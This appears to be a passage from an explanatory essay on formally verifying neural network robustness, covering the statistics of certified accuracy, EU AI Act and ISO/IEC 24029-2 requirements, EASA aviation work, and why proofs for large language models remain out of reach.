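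ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, warns that a local guarantee applies only to the test sample it was proved for. Any claim about future inputs is a statistical estimate.

Melis and colleagues proved robustness at ε = 2/255 for 65.08% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If these images are a random sample of those the network will receive, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 10,000), or about 0.48 percentage points. The proofs are certain, but the share of future images on which the verifier would succeed is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 64.1% to 66.0%.

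Even if a verifier proved robustness for all of 10,000 random test images, other images could lack it. If 0.03% of all images lacked robustness, a sample of this size would contain none of them about 5% of the time. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the share is below 0.03%. Showing at the same confidence that the share is below one in a million would take about three million test images without a failure.

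The larger uncertainty is whether future inputs will resemble the test set. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's new X-ray machine, which can change how the images look. Similarly, the MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so results on them may not apply to digits in a phone photograph. Even a narrow confidence interval does not account for such changes, because it is valid only if future inputs resemble the test set.

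An operator can avoid the estimate by running the verifier on each new input. Nobody has labelled that input yet, so the verifier can prove only that the network gives the same label throughout the ball around it. This is still useful, because if an attacker moved the input by at most ε, the original is in the same ball and the attack did not change the network's label. But the network may have mislabelled the original.

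This check also requires more robustness than the usual test. An altered copy can be ε away from the original, and the ball around the copy extends another ε, so every altered copy is guaranteed to pass only if the network is robust within 2ε of the original. Each check can also take minutes, which is too slow for a car.

### What law and standards ask for

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but it does not require proofs of robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their technical protections must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention formal verification or set any perturbation size. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require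 them to declare certified accuracy.

Nolte and colleagues explain that the Act treats adversarial inputs as a cybersecurity issue and uses "robustness" for unintentional errors and faults. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to such faults but only "resilient" to attacks, which Nolte and colleagues read as a slightly lower standard. In their view, the Act does not require complex models to resist every attack, because nobody can foresee them all and the Act allows some remaining risk.

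Providers must also take account of the state of the art, so a proof could help them show compliance, and better verifiers might eventually raise the standard considered appropriate for small networks. However, a provider can comply without a proof.

These rules do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

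Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the general requirements into technical ones. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. It is still unclear whether any of the others will require proofs.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is more specific, but it is a voluntary standard and is not yet one of the Act's harmonised standards. It sets out how to use formal methods and does not oblige anyone to use them. Its mandatory wording applies to people who choose to follow it:

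- They must define the set of possible inputs by clear attributes.
- To prove that a network copes with noisy inputs, they must state a stability property, meaning a limit on how much the output may change.
- They must state the ranges of inputs and outputs for which they checked the property.
- They may compare two networks only if both perform the same task and face the same check on the same inputs.

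The standard recommends stability checks for any network that makes decisions, such as a classifier. It also recommends that training data represent the data the network will receive in use. It does not specify how large a region should be or what share of test images needs a proof.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could support the approval of machine-learning systems in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. Their practical example was a network that estimates how long a piece of equipment will remain usable. In a presentation, Collins Aerospace (2023) describes the outcome as a proposal to treat formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for several certification objectives. A means of compliance is a way for an applicant to show that a system meets an objective, so the proposal would allow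 proofs as evidence without requiring them.

EASA is still developing its guidance. Its *MLEAP Final Report*, from a later research project on approving machine learning, notes that several areas need more research before there are efficient and practical means of compliance. EASA plans to use the findings in its AI rulemaking.

### Should anyone expect such proofs for large general-purpose models?

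The case for proofs is in one respect more urgent for large language models, because people find new ways around the models' safety training. A failed attempt doesn't show that no other would succeed, just as a failed attack on an image classifier doesn't show that the classifier is robust. ISO/IEC 24029-2 states that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness but that proving it takes formal analysis. It also says that formal methods apply to all types of neural network but can have trouble with large ones.

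Network size is a serious obstacle to verification. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Even the winner of their 2026 competition left many properties unsolved on image transformers with about 70,000 parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger. Parameter count is an imperfect guide to difficulty, as the results for VGG-16 showed, but nothing in the competition suggests that current tools could verify a full language model.

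Deciding what to prove is even harder. A slightly altered image should keep its label, but text has no obvious equivalent of a slight change, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. One way to define a region is to list approved substitutions for each word. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable alternatives, there are 6²⁰ versions, or nearly 4 × 10¹⁵. That is far too many to check one by one, and a box around the versions' embeddings would have the same drawback as in the safeNLP benchmark.

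The attacker is also less restricted, because someone trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot can type anything. This puts them in the last row of the table of attackers. A proof about small changes to one harmless prompt would not stop them. The property would have to cover nearly all possible prompts. It would also need a formula for a harmful answer, which nobody has and a faster verifier would not provide.

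European rules do not currently require such proofs. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models, according to a European Parliament briefing. It refers providers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

A more realistic aim is to prove something about a smaller part of the system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender can often add protection outside the network. For example, a voice assistant can tell its owner about every command it receives. Similarly, a company could let a language model propose payments but have a short program reject any above a fixed amount. Engineers could verify that program with ordinary methods, and the limit would hold whatever the model proposed, though harmful payments below the limit could still go through.
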